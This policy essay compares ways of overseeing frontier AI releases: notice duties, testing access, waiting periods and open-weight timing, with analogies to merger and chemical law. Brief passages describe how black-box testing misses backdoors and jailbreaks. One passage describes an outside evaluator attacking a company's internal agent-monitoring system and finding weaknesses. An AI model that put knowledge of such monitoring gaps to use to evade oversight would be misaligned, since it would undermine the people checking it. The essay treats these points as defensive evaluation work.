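The most basic benefit of notice is that regulators learn the model exists. European officials seem to have started seeking access to Claude Mythos Preview only when Anthropic announced it. Earlier notice could have let them start weeks or months sooner, although the Commission had no power to insist on access until August.

Notice also gives evaluators time to prepare. UK AISI seems to have built much of its simulated test for GPT-6 Astra in the few weeks before the launch, so another month's notice would presumably have helped. But UK AISI could expect to get the model, and evaluators who don't expect access have less reason to prepare. Officials could still warn hospitals and software companies that a model with strong hacking abilities is coming.

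In the EU, a notice makes it easier for the AI Office to justify asking about a model. A company that has notified the office of a model with systemic risk can hardly argue that officials have no reason to ask about it, even if it disputes what powers they have before release.

A duty to notify also makes it illegal to conceal a new model, which would otherwise break no rule. In the EU, a developer that does so risks a fine. The deterrent effect depends on the size of the fine, which was trivial under the Defense Production Act, and on the chance of getting caught. An authority that cannot look inside the company would mostly learn of an unreported model from a whistleblower or from the launch.

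Officials who know about a launch can ask the developer to change it. OpenAI changed its GPT-5.6 launch when asked, though the Fable 5 shutdown was an implicit threat.

Some US officials seem to want roughly this arrangement. Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said in October 2026 that the government should be informed at each step without holding developers back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was also considering mandatory incident reports. The task force's recommendations are due 120 days from October 4, or around February 1, 2027.

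### What a notice leaves out

The main weakness of notice without access is that the authority learns only what the developer decides to measure and report. For example, the 2023 order required developers to report test results but did not require them to run any tests.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. A company that stopped testing after two days because its model looked harmless could send the AI Office a report very similar to one from a company that stopped to meet a launch date. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. That would improve the reports, but officials would still depend on developers to describe their choices honestly.

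Officials also can't check a developer's report without access to the model. UK AISI's tests made Astra look worse than OpenAI's own tests did, which could happen even if OpenAI hid nothing.

A regulator that receives notice without access to the model may have no way to delay its release. Article 52 of the EU AI Act has no waiting period, and the proposed BIS rule would have let a developer release a model while officials were still reading its answers.

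Notice can reduce a regulator's leverage, because a developer may treat silence as consent. Officials had reportedly raised no objection to the launch of Fable 5, which made their position look much weaker when they forced the model offline. Officials who lack the time or staff to follow up on notices may also share the blame for a bad release.

Notice seems to give regulators leverage mainly when they also have some other power, such as the Commission's power to demand access or, less comfortably, the ability to threaten an export order.

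### An illustration with hypothetical numbers

It can help to break the prevention of a harmful release into three factors:

chance of prevention = chance of a serious flaw × chance that someone finds it in time × chance that the authority can act

The following numbers are hypothetical and only show how the factors interact. Suppose that, without intervention, developers would release 100 of every 1,000 models with a serious flaw. With notice alone, the authority learns of 10% of these flaws in time, because some developers report bad results, and it persuades the developer to wait in 20% of those cases. Access raises the chance of finding a flaw to 50%, and blocking power raises the chance of acting on it to 90%. That chance is not 100% because a court might disagree, or the model might cause harm inside the company.

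| What the authority has | Flawed models | Found in time | Authority can act | Harmful releases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice alone | 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Notice and access | 100 | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| Notice and blocking power | 100 | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Notice, access and blocking power | 100 | 50% | 90% | 45 |

Compared with notice alone, adding access prevents eight more harmful releases, adding blocking power prevents seven more, and adding both prevents 43 more. Access lets an authority find problems and blocking power lets it act on them, so either one alone adds little. In China's filing system, officials can use the model and withhold a filing number, so the second and third factors are both high for political content. The published standard does not test hacking ability, so the second factor is probably close to zero for that risk.

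The first factor can also change, because developers who expect outsiders to test their models may take more care. If that reduced the number of flawed models from 100 to 80, the authority in the last row would prevent 36 harmful releases instead of 45, but the number that got through would fall from 55 to 44. The number of blocked releases would therefore be a poor measure of a regulator's effectiveness, because the best regulator might block very few.

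If testers also wrongly flagged 5% of the 900 sound models, they would raise 45 false alarms alongside 50 correct ones. An authority that blocked every flagged model would be wrong almost half the time, so it would need to examine each one more closely before blocking it.

In reality the factors also depend on each other. A convincing demonstration of a flaw makes it easier for regulators to act, and a developer that conceals flaws is probably less likely to agree to their requests.

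### How long testing takes and what it needs

How much access raises the second factor depends on how long testers have and what they can do with the model. The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that independent testers rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

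An evaluation lasting twenty business days, or four weeks, would just about fit within the 30-day maximum in the US order of June 2026, though developers may offer less time.

With three weeks of access or less, testers can try known attacks and public benchmarks, which tend to reveal only obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Charnock and colleagues conclude that longer access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. But during 20 days of access, the developer may change the model so much that the testers' version no longer matches the one it releases.

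The kind of access testers get matters as much as the time they have to test. With black-box access, they can only send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. This is a poor way to find jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off), because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. With grey-box access, testers also see some of the model's internal signals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and can fine-tune it on their own data. With white-box access, testers can see all the internal calculations, so they can look for abilities that the model does not show in its answers.

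The same paper matches these levels to different releases. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access would suit a model with clearly stronger abilities. White-box access might suit a very large advance, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result. A law that lets officials block a model would therefore seem to require the deepest access, which developers are most reluctant to give.

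Tests of a finished model also miss risks that come from how the company uses it. METR ran the first "embedded" assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the company, at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not query the model involved or see the infrastructure data directly, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even embedded evaluators, then, may not get enough access. The paper recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

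Voluntary access can also end for reasons unrelated to testing. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain unreleased models, but had reversed that request by October 11, 2026, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI has published some of the best evidence about new models, but it had no legal right to access them.

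### What a waiting period adds

Other industries have long combined notice with a fixed wait. Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. According to the FTC, the companies then have to wait 30 days (15 for cash tender offers and bankruptcies) unless the agencies let them go ahead sooner.

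One agency takes the case. If it needs to know more, it issues a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then can't complete the deal until they have substantially complied and, in most cases, waited another 30 days. The agency has to persuade a court to stop the merger. If the agency does nothing, the deal can go ahead.

Merger notification puts little burden on most companies. They reported 2,006 deals to US antitrust agencies in the 2025 fiscal year, and the agencies issued 41 second requests for more information, about 2% of the deals, according to National Law Review. An AI regulator could work the same way, with a short first look at every model and a longer one for the few that raise concerns.

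A waiting period also gives companies a reason to answer quickly. A merging company that is slow to answer a second request delays its own deal, whereas a slow answer to an Article 91 request from the Commission doesn't delay a developer's release. Merger agencies often don't need to win in court, because some companies accept conditions or drop a deal once they learn that the agency is likely to object.

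The US rules for new chemicals have a longer wait and a stricter final step. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts to make or import a new chemical, and the EPA can extend its review by up to 90 days. The notice must include the safety data the company has, but the Act shares a weakness with the 2023 AI order because it does not require the company to run a standard set of tests first.

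Congress fixed part of the problem in 2016. Until then, a company could start production if the EPA let the 90 days run out. Now the EPA must first decide on the chemical's risks, and it must restrict or prohibit production if it has too little information. Companies therefore have a reason to supply data, because missing data delays them.

The rules for medicines developed in the same direction. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962, Congress extended this to 180 days and added a requirement for clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. Both laws followed disasters, so it may be risky to start with a weak duty and count on strengthening it later.

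The American AI Security Act would create a waiting period before the release of some AI models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after substantial modifications, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. Like the other bills in Congress, the bill lapses in January 2027 if lawmakers do not pass it.

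| Regime | Wait after notice | Extension | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers | 30 days | Until the companies comply with a second request, then usually 30 days | The deal can go ahead |
| New chemicals in the US | 90 days | Up to 90 days | The company has to keep waiting |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | 30 days | Up to 30 days | The developer can release the model |
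| EU AI Act, Article 52 | None | None | The developer can release the model |

The comparison with mergers fails in several ways. Antitrust officials work mostly from documents and interviews, and the facts about the companies already exist when they file. With AI, someone has to test the model to produce the evidence. A wait without access would therefore give officials a month to read the developer's own reports, and the second factor in the illustration would hardly change. The wait in the Gottheimer bill is more valuable because the NSA would have the model while it waits.

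Chemicals are a closer match, since a new molecule may also have little safety data. But the molecule stays the same after the company notifies the EPA, while a model may change. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes systems that companies continuously fine-tune, connect to other systems and copy into new versions, with no natural checkpoint for a regulator to examine. A merger has one closing date, so it is clear what the waiting period delays. For a model, the law would have to specify which version starts the waiting period and how large a change restarts it.

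AI also moves faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, 2026 and began releasing Astra 56 days later, so a 30-day wait would have taken more than half the time between them. But regulators would have few cases, perhaps one new model a week above the EU's threshold by 2028, compared with about 39 merger filings a week in the US. Each model would need much more technical work than most mergers, though.

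### Objections to mandatory access

The most common objection to mandatory testing is that it delays useful products, including tools for defending computer systems. Developers can avoid much of this delay by giving notice early, so that officials can start testing an intermediate checkpoint while the company is still running its own tests. Officials would still have to repeat some tests on the final version, so some delay would remain. For a minor update, even a short delay may outweigh the benefit of testing.

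Developers also worry about leaks. Evaluators who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and a list of weaknesses in its safety filters would be valuable to attackers. Someone who tests models for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can use most kinds of deeper access through an interface, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. They recommend supervised testing on the company's premises, with background checks, limits on what testers may take away, and a temporary ban on joining a competitor.

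These measures seem adequate for most tests, so the Commission should probably use its power to request a copy of the weights only rarely, because a second copy could also be stolen.

A more serious problem is that governments may not be able to do the testing. The EU's enforcement unit is small, and the European Commission has used its *Call for participants* to ask experts for input on embedded evaluations. In the US, CAISI still had no permanent basis in law in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. If a law made every release wait for an agency that couldn't test the model, it would delay releases without making the public safer.

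One answer is to let the developer go ahead if the agency misses its deadline, as the Gottheimer bill would. That protects developers but makes the system depend on the agency having enough staff, and an administration that dislikes the law could disable it by not hiring anyone.

Regulators can also borrow expertise. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* describes how CAISI already does this through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. Private testers could help too, although Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Officials also learn to test models by testing them, so if they wait until they are ready, they may never start.

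Officials could also misuse the power to punish companies they dislike. Holding back a model for a month can do a lot of damage, even if they never formally block it. Such misuse is a realistic worry in the US. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was out as CAISI's director after four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

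Courts and deadlines can limit regulators' leverage. The FTC needs a court order to stop a merger, and Anthropic's draft bill takes the same approach to models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Officials had no testing law to use against Anthropic in June 2026, but they used export law instead. A testing statute with clear criteria would give a hostile administration a new tool, but it might also make improvised uses of other laws harder to defend.

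The last objection is that approval systems favor large companies, because a start-up with one product cannot afford lawyers, dedicated staff and a month without sales. *Certified Safe*, which supports approval before both training and release, lists the burden on innovation among five main challenges, along with writing a complete list of safety requirements and designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them. These challenges are reasons to be cautious about full approval, in which a developer must prove that its model is safe.

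Objections about the burden on developers are weaker against a duty to provide access, because the government does the testing and the developer doesn't have to prove anything. Lawmakers could reduce the remaining burden by paying for the tests and setting the threshold high enough to leave out small developers. But a high threshold could also leave out distilled and efficient models, which can be dangerous too.

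### Why open weights make the timing matter more

An authority can still intervene after the release of a closed model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, so the third factor in the illustration was still high three days after launch. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, that factor drops almost to zero.

The drug disaster that led to the 1938 law shows how much it matters to act before release, even with a physical product. An American company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine containing a poison before anyone had tested it for toxicity. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people died. The recall could still save lives because nobody could drink the bottles that inspectors seized, whereas removing one copy of a model's weights leaves the other copies usable.

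Arab48 notes that an open license does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the EU's duties. But any fine would come long after the weights had spread, so it could mainly influence the developer's next release.

Open-weight models also need more thorough testing, because users can remove the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for evaluating models that users can modify. A black-box test of the release version would mostly measure safeguards that users could then remove.

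A law could therefore let a developer launch a closed model during testing, since the developer can still withdraw it, but require the full 20 business days of grey-box or white-box testing before anyone publishes a model's weights. During that wait, the developer could sell access to the model, which would bring in revenue and might reveal problems the testers missed.

Many open-weight developers are smaller than OpenAI or Google, so this would put the longest wait on the companies least able to handle it. But it would only need to apply to models that go beyond what people can already download. If a similar model is already public, another one adds little danger, so there is little reason to make its developer wait.
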